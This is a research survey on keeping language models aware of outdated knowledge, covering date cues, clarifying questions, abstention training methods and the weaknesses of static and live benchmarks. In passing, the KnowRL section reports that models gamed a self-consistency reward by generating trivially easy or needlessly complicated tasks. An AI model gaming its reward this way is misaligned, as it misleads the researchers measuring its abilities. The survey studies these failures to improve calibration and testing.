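The models differed greatly. After a clock check, DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the appointment as upcoming in 20 of 24 replies, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in none of 21. The researchers also included a note saying that the user had planned to rest tonight and continue tomorrow. The note almost answers the user's question, and some models repeated it nearly word for word. It has the same defect as Maya's memory note, because the meaning of "tonight" depends on when the model reads it.

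Putting today's date in the request reduced outdated advice from 60% of replies to 24%. Stating that the appointment had passed eliminated outdated advice, but about half the replies then used words associated with a completed appointment, although the user might have missed or moved it. The count came from a word search that also caught cautious phrasing, so the share that assumed the user had attended is probably lower.

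A system could compare the dates itself and pass the result to the model, which is easy for a calendar entry. *ChronoState* (2026) proposes giving the model the elapsed time as a hidden signal instead of text. With either approach, the assistant still has to ask what happened at the appointment.

### What a question costs

Answering questions takes the user's time. A careful answer to Maya might depend on her country, the date she moved, her other income and her family. If an assistant asked about all of these every time, she would soon stop using it. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) reports that a participant in a trial of automated health coaching wished the system had some memory because "I don't like to repeat every single day to the same person."

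*Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that when requests for software changes are incomplete, performance often levels off or falls as the model asks more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37%, with an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

An assistant could choose its questions as it chooses its searches, by considering both how likely a detail is to be wrong and how much harm the mistake would do. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance Maya has moved abroad since March, and that following the wrong country's tax rules would cost her €2,000. The expected loss is €20, which easily justifies a question that takes her five seconds. If there is a 10% chance that her taste in food has changed, and a disappointing recipe would cost her €2, the expected loss is only 20 cents. The assistant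 should therefore ask about the country first, even though it is less likely to have changed.

Memory saves the user from repeating things, but a record of someone's addresses, illnesses and finances can do harm if it leaks or if an agent passes it to the wrong person. Keeping a dated history instead of only the latest details would help with Maya's tax return for last year, but it would also store more about her life. A system could reduce the risk by letting her see and delete its notes, and by asking for sensitive details only when a request needs them.

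The assistant could answer Maya's question and check its note at the same time: "In March you told me that you lived in Ireland. If that's still true, here is how to estimate your tax. If you've moved, tell me when and where." This takes her almost no effort if the note is right. It works less well when an agent files a form or otherwise acts without showing her a draft, because she can't correct an assumption she hasn't seen.

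Asking can also make users less careful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept a response that broke one of their requirements if the assistant had asked about that requirement. After telling the assistant that she lives in Portugal, Maya may be less likely to check whether it has applied the Portuguese rules correctly.

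## Can training keep a model's sense of its gaps up to date?

Dates, search and memory systems all leave the model's weights unchanged. Developers can also change the weights by training a model to decline questions it can't answer. But that training relies on examples from a particular day, and both the model and the world keep changing afterwards.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) set out a recipe that many later methods follow. They asked a model a set of questions with known answers, once each. They put the questions it answered correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set, then fine-tuned the model on both. Each training example gave the question and the correct answer, asked whether the model was sure, and ended with "I am sure" for certain questions or "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. In a variant, they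 replaced the correct answer to each uncertain question with an expression of uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their trained models were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, using a ranking score with a maximum of 100. On exam questions from subjects left out of the training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. On unfamiliar topics in another question set, the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. These results only partly support the paper's claim that the ability to decline to answer is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks.

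A model trained on such examples could learn that it is unsure about particular questions and topics, or it could learn a general rule of saying "I am unsure" whenever its internal signals are weak. The transfer to new subjects suggests that the models learned some of the general rule, which should stay useful for longer. But the rule doesn't catch stale answers, because a model's internal signals can be just as strong for an outdated fact as for a current one.

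### Labels that go out of date

Each label describes one version of a model, judged against one set of correct answers. The table shows how labels for the permit question could become wrong.

| What happens after the labelling | Label | What the label now teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Further training gives the model the answer | "I don't know" | Declining a question it can answer |
| The council replaces registration with a licence | "I am sure" | Confidence in a stale answer |
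| The council restores an old rule that the model remembers | "I don't know" | Declining a question it would get right |
| The system starts to supply the current bylaw | "I don't know" | Declining despite having the answer |

The problem in the top row can arise during the training that uses the labels. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call it "dynamic conflict". They briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on exam questions that it already answered correctly and with certainty, then retested it on the others. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5, though some increases may have been too small to change the answer. R-Tuning's main version probably makes the conflict worse, because each example that labels the model unsure also shows it the correct answer.

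Wrong labels lead to needless refusals. Zhu and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, this kind of training cut the share of trivia questions answered correctly from 45.05% to 28.57%. Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, starts with a short rehearsal like the one above and drops any "I don't know" example on which the model improved. It then keeps the correct answers the model was most certain of and the wrong answers it was least certain of, so that similar questions are less likely to get opposite labels.

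When a fact changes, a model is usually still confident in its old answer, so CRaFT's selection would tend to leave that question out of the "I don't know" examples even if the developer had an up-to-date answer key.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, retest the model between rounds of training. They sample several answers to each question and sort the questions into "mastered", "confused" and "missing" by how often the model is right and how uncertain it is. The model then trains on material suited to each group, such as basic facts for missing knowledge and clearer sub-questions for confused knowledge. A second stage uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This stage concentrates the model's probabilities when an answer is right and spreads them out when it is wrong.

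Across 11 question sets, one full cycle raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 25.8% to 45.0%, and a second raised it to 48.3%. Most of the first cycle's gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 43.9% without the confidence adjustment. The second cycle also gave the model more training, so fresh labels may explain only part of its gain. On a separate test of self-knowledge, the trained model attempted 63% of the answerable questions, while a rival method refused 98% of them.

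Retesting the model keeps the labels in line with its weights, but it doesn't detect changes in the world. If the answer key still lists the outdated answer "registration", a model that answers "registration" will count as having mastered the question in every cycle.

The right label also depends on the model's documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts the recipe by basing the labels on what a model knows when it has retrieved text. Such a label would need revising whenever someone adds or removes the relevant document.

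### What should a wrong answer cost?

A developer can use reinforcement learning to set a price for mistakes instead of labelling each question. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If its answer has a probability q of being right, then

expected reward for answering = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−c) = (1 + c)q − c

If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability q of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

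*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state this threshold in their instructions. (It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Without such an instruction, a model may answer despite a high risk of error. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. If its confidence was accurate, that threshold would make sense only if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.6.

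The threshold works only if q is the chance that the answer is right today. In the earlier example, a model was 90% confident in the name of an office-holder, but after 18 months the chance that the name was still right had fallen to 67%. With a penalty of 3, answering would earn an average of 0.90 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.60 points if the 90% were still accurate, but at 67% the average is 0.67 − 3 × 0.33 = −0.32. A larger penalty would raise the confidence required for every answer, including those that are very unlikely to change.

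### Why one model struggled to follow different thresholds

A medical service might want 95% accuracy from a model and a quiz app only 50%, so a single model that could follow any accuracy threshold stated in the prompt would be useful. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of an earlier attempt at this to GRPO, a common training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

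Suppose six of eight sampled answers are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is 0.5, and a wrong answer falls 1.5 points below it. With a penalty of 9, the average is −1.5, and a wrong answer falls 7.5 points below it. But the standard deviation also grows fivefold, from 0.87 to 4.33. Dividing by it gives a wrong answer a score of −1.73 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training. The same is true of any group with only two different rewards, and groups with all three outcomes were rare.

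He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards for high thresholds as training went on, because very large penalties made training unstable. With these changes, when the target stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, a model with four billion weights raised its abstentions from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still below the highest target.

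The method did much better on mathematics than on recalling facts. The table compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger model, Qwen3-30B. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy fell short of the target, across ten targets from 0 to 90%. A model that was always wrong would have a shortfall of 0.45. In the net score, each right answer adds 1 minus the target, each wrong answer subtracts the target, and declining every question gives a score of zero.

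| Test | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, new method | Net score, ordinary training | Net score, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.329 | 0.353 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| AA-Omniscience (recall of facts) | 0.265 | 0.209 | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (recall of facts) | 0.372 | 0.368 | −0.309 | −0.132 |

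On both recall tests, the new method reduced the losses, but the model would still have scored higher by declining every question. The training used only mathematics and HotpotQA questions, which may explain some of the difference. He and colleagues point out that errors on SimpleQA more often come from missing facts, which makes it harder to use confidence to separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't. A test on facts that have changed would probably be harder still, because the model would have learned the old answer.

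### Is a consistent judgement an accurate one?

Rewarding a model for right answers requires an answer key that someone keeps up to date. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trains a model without one. The model generates tasks that it classifies as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that match the majority. If all eight are "feasible", the reward is 1, and if five are, it is 0.625.

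After up to 30 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's judgements of its own tasks improved from 33.6% to 43.1%. Kale and Dhami describe this as a 28% gain, which is relative to the starting score. On SelfAware, a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1. Qwen2.5-7B improved by similar amounts.

The 43.1% measures consistency, or how often a model agrees with its earlier judgement of whether a task is feasible. SelfAware is better evidence because its labels come from outside the model, but a model can do well on it by recognising kinds of question that have no answer, even if it doesn't know which facts it has failed to learn.

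A reward for consistency is not enough when facts change. A model that has learned City A's old permit rule could judge eight times out of eight that it can answer a question about the rule, and it would get the full reward both before and after the council changes the law.

The models also learned to exploit the reward by producing very easy or needlessly complicated tasks, on which agreement was more likely, so the researchers had to filter those out. The listed settings include a temperature of zero for the judgements, at which a model normally gives almost the same response every time. If the researchers used that setting for all eight judgements, agreement would have been high from the start and the reward would have been a poor measure of what the model knew.

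One task that Qwen classed as infeasible was extracting social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model might decline this because it is harmful, even if it has the ability. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that training a model to refuse harmful requests can interfere with training it to refuse when it lacks knowledge. Models trained on safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second lost general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Training in the opposite order largely avoided these losses.

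### Training on questions about time

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about particular periods. They used TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions paired with long passages. Some of the questions have no valid answer for the period they ask about. For example, when asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the correct response was "No Answer".

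The researchers collected step-by-step solutions from OpenAI's o1 model, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned a small model on them. They then used reinforcement learning. Correctly replying "No Answer" earned 1 point, a perfect answer to an answerable question earned 2, and wrong answers and mistaken abstentions earned nothing. (Partly matching answers earned something in between, and every response in the right format earned another half point.)

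The resulting model, with only 1.5 billion weights, exactly matched the correct answer on 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones. Without any special training, GPT-4o scored 40.0% and 30.0%, and OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than the small model on both sets. On the easier questions, reinforcement learning raised the rate at which the model recognised unanswerable questions by 20% compared with fine-tuning alone, but on the harder ones the model recognised fewer of them.

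The reward may explain some of this, because it favours guessing. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a question has no answer and a 35% chance that its best guess is right. Guessing would earn 0.70 points on average and abstaining only 0.60, even though the guess is probably wrong. The reward also gives no credit for admitting ignorance, since "No Answer" earns the same as a wrong answer when the question has an answer that the model can't find.

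The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also made a large difference. At 12.4%, the model mostly did not use the option to abstain, but at 50% it abstained every time.

The model's training on when to abstain did not carry over to other subjects. On SQuAD, a reading test that does not focus on time, the original small model correctly declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions. After reinforcement learning on the easier time questions, it declined 11 of them, and after training on the harder ones, it declined one. The original model was far too cautious and also declined 1,047 answerable questions, but the training almost removed its tendency to abstain instead of making it more selective.

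The task in TimeQA is also limited to deciding whether a passage answers a question about the past. A model can do this without working out whether the world has changed since the passage appeared or since its own training ended, so TimeQA doesn't test whether the model stays up to date.

### What new facts do to old caution

An obvious remedy for outdated knowledge is to train the model on new facts. But Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, found that this can destroy a model's willingness to say that it doesn't know. They link the problem to a 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

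Researchers fine-tuned two models on questions and answers about news from January to June 2025, after both models' training cutoffs. The models learned the new facts almost perfectly. The researchers then asked questions the models had no way of answering and had people judge whether the replies admitted this.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B admits not knowing | Qwen2.5-7B admits not knowing |
|---|---|---|
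| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0% | 5.8% |
| R-Tuning | 0% | 6.8% |
| Mixing other data into the training | 65.4% | 78.0% |
| SEAT | 97.7% | 100% |

Kevin Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis on 21 April 2025. Asked about this before any fine-tuning, Llama replied that it was not aware of a death announced by Farrell that day. After fine-tuning on an unrelated set of invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy". A version fine-tuned with LoRA answered that Ringo Starr had died.

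A likely reason is that every example in ordinary fine-tuning contains a confident answer to a question the model couldn't answer, so the model learns to answer such questions in general. SEAT limits this by leaving about 80% of the weights unchanged and by making a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real one. On the copies, the training keeps the model's output close to what it was before. For example, if a developer taught the model that City A now requires a licence, the model would also practise giving its original response about an invented city.

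SEAT's invented names and frozen weights both helped. After training on a set of invented facts, Llama answered that it didn't know in 95% of cases with the full method, 81% without the invented names and 63% without the frozen weights. The models trained with SEAT still recalled 99% of ordinary facts, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to answer.

But a new fact should sometimes make a model less sure of related ones. If City A brought in licences because of a new national law, the old registration rules in other cities are also in doubt. SEAT is designed to stop what a model learns about one subject from affecting similar ones, so it might suppress that useful doubt along with the false answers. Shen and colleagues tested whether models still decline questions they have never been able to answer, but not whether models become less confident in old answers that the new facts undermine.

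Results from earlier sections suggest that this kind of revision is difficult. When users mentioned a change in conversation, the models in *STALE* were better at recognising the change than its consequences. *Knowledge editing*, which alters particular weights to replace a single fact, may have a similar problem. When the Stanford researchers edited the year that a model stated as the current one, the year implied by its verbs barely changed. This is conjecture, but an edit that replaces "registration" with "licence" might leave the model as confident as before about everything that followed from the old rule.

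### Retrain, add an outside check or teach a habit?

The best argument for frequent retraining is that it removes gaps instead of just flagging them. If people hold an office for five years on average, a model's correct answer about who holds it has a 95% chance of still being right after three months, but only a 74% chance after 18. The developer can also measure each new version of the model and replace old labels. But the *SEAT* results show that an update can make the model less cautious, so the developer would have to retest its caution every time. Retraining also can't teach a model about yesterday's council vote or Maya's move to Portugal.

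An outside component could take over the arithmetic. A program has access to a clock, and a developer can correct its estimates without changing the model's weights. If a user wants answers that are right with a given probability today, the program can work out how confident the model must have been at its cutoff:

required confidence = target accuracy today / chance that the fact has survived

For a target of 75%, with the same constant rates of change as before, this gives:

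| Average duration of the fact | Required after 6 months | Required after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Over 100%, so search or abstain | Over 100%, so search or abstain |
| 5 years | 83% | Over 100%, so search or abstain |
| 50 years | 76% | 77% |

The program could put the required figure in the prompt of a model that follows stated targets, like the one He and colleagues trained. This is only a proposal, and that model's poor results on recalling facts show that it isn't ready. The program would also need good estimates of how long facts stay true, and existing ones are rough. An outside judge isn't necessarily better than the model. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect unanswerable questions, but it raised another model's exact matches on the easier set only from 8.9% to 11.4%, though that model's own weak answers also limited the result.

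An outside program works best when the changing fact is visible in the question. When it isn't, as in the requests that led models to recommend people who had died, the model itself has to identify which facts its answer depends on. This is the best argument for training general habits, such as checking dates and treating old facts as uncertain, which also don't go out of date when a particular fact changes.

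The evidence that such habits transfer is mixed. Dhingra and colleagues' models, trained on dated news, became less certain about frequently changing facts in later years, but the ability to abstain that Zhou and colleagues trained almost disappeared on other subjects. A more direct approach, also conjectural, would be to question a model whose training data ended two years ago, putting various dates from those two years in the prompts. The developer already knows what was true on each date, so the reward could penalise answers that were out of date by then. The model might learn to trust its memory less as the date gets later, and to lose trust faster in facts that change often, such as a team's coach, than in facts that rarely change, such as a country's capital. The test would have to use facts left out of the training, because otherwise the model could just learn which of the practice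 answers had changed.

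## Why can fixed test sets miss these failures?

Suppose a developer has trained a model to doubt old facts and wants to know whether the training worked. The usual tool is a *static benchmark*, a test whose questions and correct answers don't change after publication. It could easily mislead the developer, because its answers may be out of date or may have been in the model's training data, its designers may have left out facts that change, or its questions may give away what the model should check.

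### Answers that have expired

In 2023, Yin and colleagues published SelfAware, the test of answerable and unanswerable questions that Kale and Dhami used. One of its questions asks which country has the most people. The answer key lists China, but India now has more. Jiang, Chang and colleagues cite this example in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025). They picked out the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests, searched the web for current answers and compared those with the keys. In July 2025, the key was out of date for 28% of SelfAware's time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 22% of them.

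These percentages are rough. People checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found about 10% of them wrong. The search system also relied on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that seem to have lost the most points unfairly on SelfAware, perhaps because each model's answers were compared partly with its own output. The estimate that 64% of the keys are outdated in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is hard to believe because random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time.

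An outdated answer key also affects a test of self-knowledge differently from a test of accuracy. SelfAware's self-knowledge score depends on whether a model treats a question as answerable, whatever answer it gives. A model that confidently gives the outdated answer "China" therefore gets full credit. The label "unanswerable" can also become outdated, as it will for Xie and colleagues' question about the 2030 World Cup.

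A test that supplies old documents can reward a model for trusting outdated information and penalise it for allowing for the documents' age. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the passages are as old as the answer key. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the key. With the passages, its answers matched the key 12.2 points more often than they matched current facts.

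### Answers that have reached the training data

Developers train new models on text from the web, which may include published test questions and their answers. Even if the questions stay out of the training data, the facts they ask about get in. In the *Minecraft* test, for instance, a model trained on a later wiki could correctly say how many armour points copper horse armour gives, and the original scoring would count that as a failure to abstain.

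Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) found in *LiveNewsBench* that Gemini 3 Pro, without search, answered 74.3% of the questions in FreshQA, a 2023 test of changing facts, but only 20.5% of their own questions about recent news. Some FreshQA answers never change and others change slowly, so the difference doesn't prove that the test leaked. Whatever the reason, a question that a model can answer from memory can't show how the model handles a gap in its knowledge. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) makes a similar point about older question sets, which models can often answer without searching.

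Leaked test questions can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model has memorised half of a test and answers that half correctly with 100% confidence. On the other half, it is 80% confident and right half the time. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 75%, so it looks overconfident by 15 points. On new questions like the ones it hadn't memorised, it would be overconfident by 30 points.

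### Facts that designers leave out

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, accepts only questions whose answers don't change over time. This keeps the answer key correct for years. Zhang and colleagues regularly replace the questions in LiveNewsBench, but they also instruct the model that drafts them to avoid any whose answer may change.

The rule removes the facts on which confidence is most likely to go wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer. It is right on 90% of questions about stable facts, but on only 60% of questions about changing ones. A test of stable facts finds no overconfidence. If 30% of the questions people actually ask concern changing facts, the model's accuracy in use is

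0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

so it is overconfident by 9 points. The result depends on the mix of questions:

| Share of questions about changing facts | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0 points |
| 10% | 87% | 3 points |
| 30% | 81% | 9 points |
| 60% | 72% | 18 points |

The 10% row is close to the existing question sets that Pletenev and colleagues examined. The 60% row may be closer to real use, because most of the questions they collected from chat assistant users had answers that could change.

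A second model might have the same accuracy as the first but be 90% confident about stable facts and 60% confident about changing ones. It would not be overconfident in use, but both models would get the same perfect result on the test of stable facts. Adding changing facts to the test helps only if someone updates the answer key. If the first model's extra errors are all stale answers, a key from the year of its training data would mark them right, and the test would again miss the overconfidence.

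### Questions that give the check away

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, include a test of what they call a model's knowledge boundary. It uses 453 expert-level questions from two existing sets, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, mostly in science and mathematics. The model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, it sees the question again and says yes or no to whether it knows how to solve it. The score is

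(right answers with "yes" + wrong answers with "no") / all questions

This is a useful measure of whether a model can judge its own ability on hard problems whose answers seldom depend on the date or the user. But the score also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that got 30% of them right and always said "no" would score 70%. A model that chose "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin would score about 50%, whatever its accuracy. Li and colleagues list a random baseline of only 20.2%, so beating it is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

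The test also can't show whether a model would have doubted itself without being asked, because the second prompt introduces the doubt. Phukan and colleagues found a large difference between prompted and unprompted doubt when the fact that needed checking was hidden inside an ordinary request.

A list of possible answers can also give away the current one. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes evolveQA, a 2025 test that draws on dated reports from two cloud-computing services and the World Health Organization. Models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write it themselves. With the list, they only had to recognise the current answer, but a user who asks about a permit doesn't provide a list.

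### How live benchmarks stay current

A *live benchmark* renews its questions or its correct answers as the world changes. FreshQA, which *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced, keeps its 600 questions and updates the answers. The questions fall into four groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year, and those with a false premise. One false-premise question asks what Donald Trump tweeted in 2022 after Elon Musk lifted his ban. Trump didn't tweet between the end of the ban and the end of that year, but he did in August 2023, so the premise stays false only because the question names the year. According to *HalluLens* (2025), FreshQA's questions can move from one group to another over time.

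RealTimeQA, another early example, replaces the questions as well. It takes them from news outlets' weekly quizzes, for which journalists have already determined the answers. DailyQA, from 2025, generates questions automatically from recent edits to Wikipedia.

LiveNewsBench shows how much checking automatically written questions need. The system starts from Wikipedia's list of current events and collects articles about each event from around 100 news outlets. GPT-5.1 then drafts a question that requires more than one article, along with its answer, and answers the question again from the same articles. The system keeps the question only if the two answers agree and GPT-5.1 finds that it follows a set of rules. One of the researchers then reviewed the remaining questions and rejected about 15%. A second researcher, from outside the project, reviewed 100 of them and rejected 19%. The full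 release cost about $700 to make, and the team plans a new one every quarter.

*LiveSearch* (2026) updates its answers without using language models. It stores each financial question as a short program that fetches the correct answer from professional data services. For instance, a question about a company's latest share price could keep the same wording while the program returned a new answer every day. Over three consecutive days, the correct answer changed for 70% of the questions.

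*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a fixed test, despite its name. It uses Wikidata facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations as they stood on 31 December 2024.

| Benchmark | What changes | Source of the correct answers | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Answers | People update them by hand | Accuracy, including on false premises |
| RealTimeQA | Questions and answers, weekly | News quizzes | Accuracy |
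| EvolveBench | Nothing since the end of 2024 | Wikidata, with corrections by hand | Accuracy, and refusals of impossible dates |
| DailyQA | Questions and answers | Wikipedia edits, with automatic checks | Accuracy |
| LiveNewsBench | Questions and answers, quarterly | News articles, checked by GPT-5.1 and partly by people | Accuracy |
| LiveSearch | Answers, daily | Programs that query financial data | Accuracy |

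None of these main scores compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, so even a test with fully up-to-date answers can miss a failure of self-knowledge. EvolveBench's questions about impossible dates come closest to testing self-knowledge. One example is who will be the US president in 2050, and the only accepted answer is "Unknown". Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer to 98% of the questions about the future, although it correctly recalled only 33% of the facts when asked about a valid date. As with SelfAware, a model can score well here without distinguishing the facts it has learned from those it hasn't. Questions about a date a few months after the model's cutoff would be a harder and more useful test.

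### Forecasts are a different kind of ignorance

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measures confidence with KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. All the questions were settled after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff he lists for the five models he tested. Each model gave an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the outcome would be "yes".

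Nel reports that every model was overconfident and that GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length, was the worst, but its reported expected calibration error of 0.395 is probably wrong. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times but gave a confidence of at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, so it seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, even when that answer was "no". If so, a confident and correct "no" counted as a serious mistake. Another of Nel's measures supports this reading. Among the questions on which GPT-5.2's confidence was above 90%, only about a third turned out "yes", but about 72% of its answers were right.

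Three of the other models show the same pattern to a lesser degree, and only Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction consistently. A safer comparison uses each model's average confidence in whichever outcome it considered more likely:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 0.120 |
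| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 |

The models still look overconfident on this measure, though Claude's 4.5 points of overconfidence could be due to chance in a sample of 300. GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst, so the results don't support Nel's claim that extended reasoning harms calibration. The test was also hard, and always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

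Good calibration on forecasts wouldn't show that a model can identify gaps in its own knowledge. A model whose training data ended before a city council's vote might reasonably give a probability of 30% both to "Will City A require a licence by next March?" and, after that March, to "Does City A require a licence?" Nobody can do much better on the first question until the council decides, but the answer to the second is on the council's website, and a model with web search should look it up.

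Calibration doesn't distinguish these cases. If a model assigns a 30% probability to each of 100 such questions and 30 turn out to be true, it is perfectly calibrated in both cases. But in the second, it has failed to find 100 answers that it could have looked up. KalshiBench removes this part of the problem. The outcomes were already settled when Nel ran the test, but he prompted the models to predict them, so no model had to work out that it had missed something.

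### What each kind of test does badly

Fixed tests have advantages. If two models answer the same questions a year apart, a difference in their scores can't come from a change in the questions. Researchers can check a fixed answer key carefully, correct it and reuse it with almost no extra work. Designers can also stop some answers from expiring by putting a date in the question. For example, FinDendro's inflation figure for June 2023, as first published, won't change.

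The difficulty of a live benchmark can shift unintentionally. If a new model scores higher this quarter than an older one did last quarter, it might be better, or the news might have been easier to follow. Running the older model on the new questions would help distinguish these explanations, but its developer may have withdrawn it.

Many live tests are also small. *OKBench* (2025) puts RealTimeQA at about 30 questions a week, while Zhang and colleagues put it at about 10 per release. A score of 70% on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 16 points. On LiveNewsBench's 200 human-checked questions, the margin is about 6 points. Measuring calibration takes even more data because forecasts are divided into bins by confidence, and only 20 of Claude's 300 forecasts on KalshiBench were in the highest-confidence bin.

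Mistakes in an automatic answer key can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, but the key is wrong for 10% of the questions. If the model's answers never match the wrong keys, its measured accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. It will appear overconfident by 9 points, as much as the changing facts produced in the earlier example. An error rate of 10% is realistic, given that people rejected 15% to 19% of the LiveNewsBench questions that had passed every automatic check.

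Live tests also favour facts that somebody records well. Questions about news, share prices and heads of state are easy to update automatically, but questions about a small town's rental rules are not. Models also tend to answer questions about well-recorded facts more accurately. On EvolveBench, they scored about 80% on heads of state and 26% on organisations. Even Wikidata's records of athletes' careers were so unreliable that Zhu and colleagues had to correct them from another source. A user's life has no public record, so tests of long-term memory have to use invented details.

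### A test that changes one thing at a time

A better test would ask the same question under different conditions and check whether the model's response changes when it should. In the permit example, suppose the model's knowledge ends in January and City A replaces registration with a licence in March. The starting prompt includes a date in June and the user's home city, City A, but no documents.

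| Change to the starting prompt | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The date is two years later | Become less confident in "registration", and check or warn the user |
| The date is two years later, and the question is about a state capital | Stay about as confident as before |
| The user has moved to City B | Answer for City B |
| The user has changed jobs | Give the same answer |
| The context includes the current bylaw | Answer "licence" with high confidence |
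| The context includes last year's bylaw | Become little or no more confident in "registration" |
| The context includes a bylaw about parking | Give the same answer with the same confidence |
| The user asks for an advertisement for her flat | Raise the permit rule without a reminder |

The cases in which nothing should change are as important as the others, because without them a model could do well by doubting everything. Researchers could score the model's behaviour by adapting the formula from *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* to average the share of necessary changes the model makes correctly with the share of unnecessary changes it avoids.

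Confidence needs a separate score, because a single question can't show whether 67% was the right level. For a large group of similar facts, researchers could compare two dates:

error = | change in average confidence − change in accuracy |

In the earlier example of an office that people hold for five years on average, accuracy falls from 90% to 67% over 18 months. A model whose confidence stayed at 90% would be overconfident by 23 points, and one whose confidence dropped to 40% would be underconfident by 27. For stable facts, accuracy would hardly change, so any large drop in confidence would count as an error.

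Zhang and Choi measured calibration on the same questions with answers from 2018 and 2021. LiveSearch keeps each question's wording and stores its dated answers, so it can track results on each question over time. Overall accuracy can hide changes in these results. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right on Monday and 75 on Tuesday, it may have missed ten that it got right on Monday and correctly answered ten that it had missed. *LiveSearch* reports that individual results do change in this way while overall accuracy stays flat.

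*ViAdminShift* (2026), a test based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores the old answers beside the new ones, so it can distinguish stale answers from other mistakes. It also includes questions about places that the reform left unchanged. A model that had learned only that Vietnam had reorganised its local government might doubt even the facts that had not changed, and these questions would reveal that.

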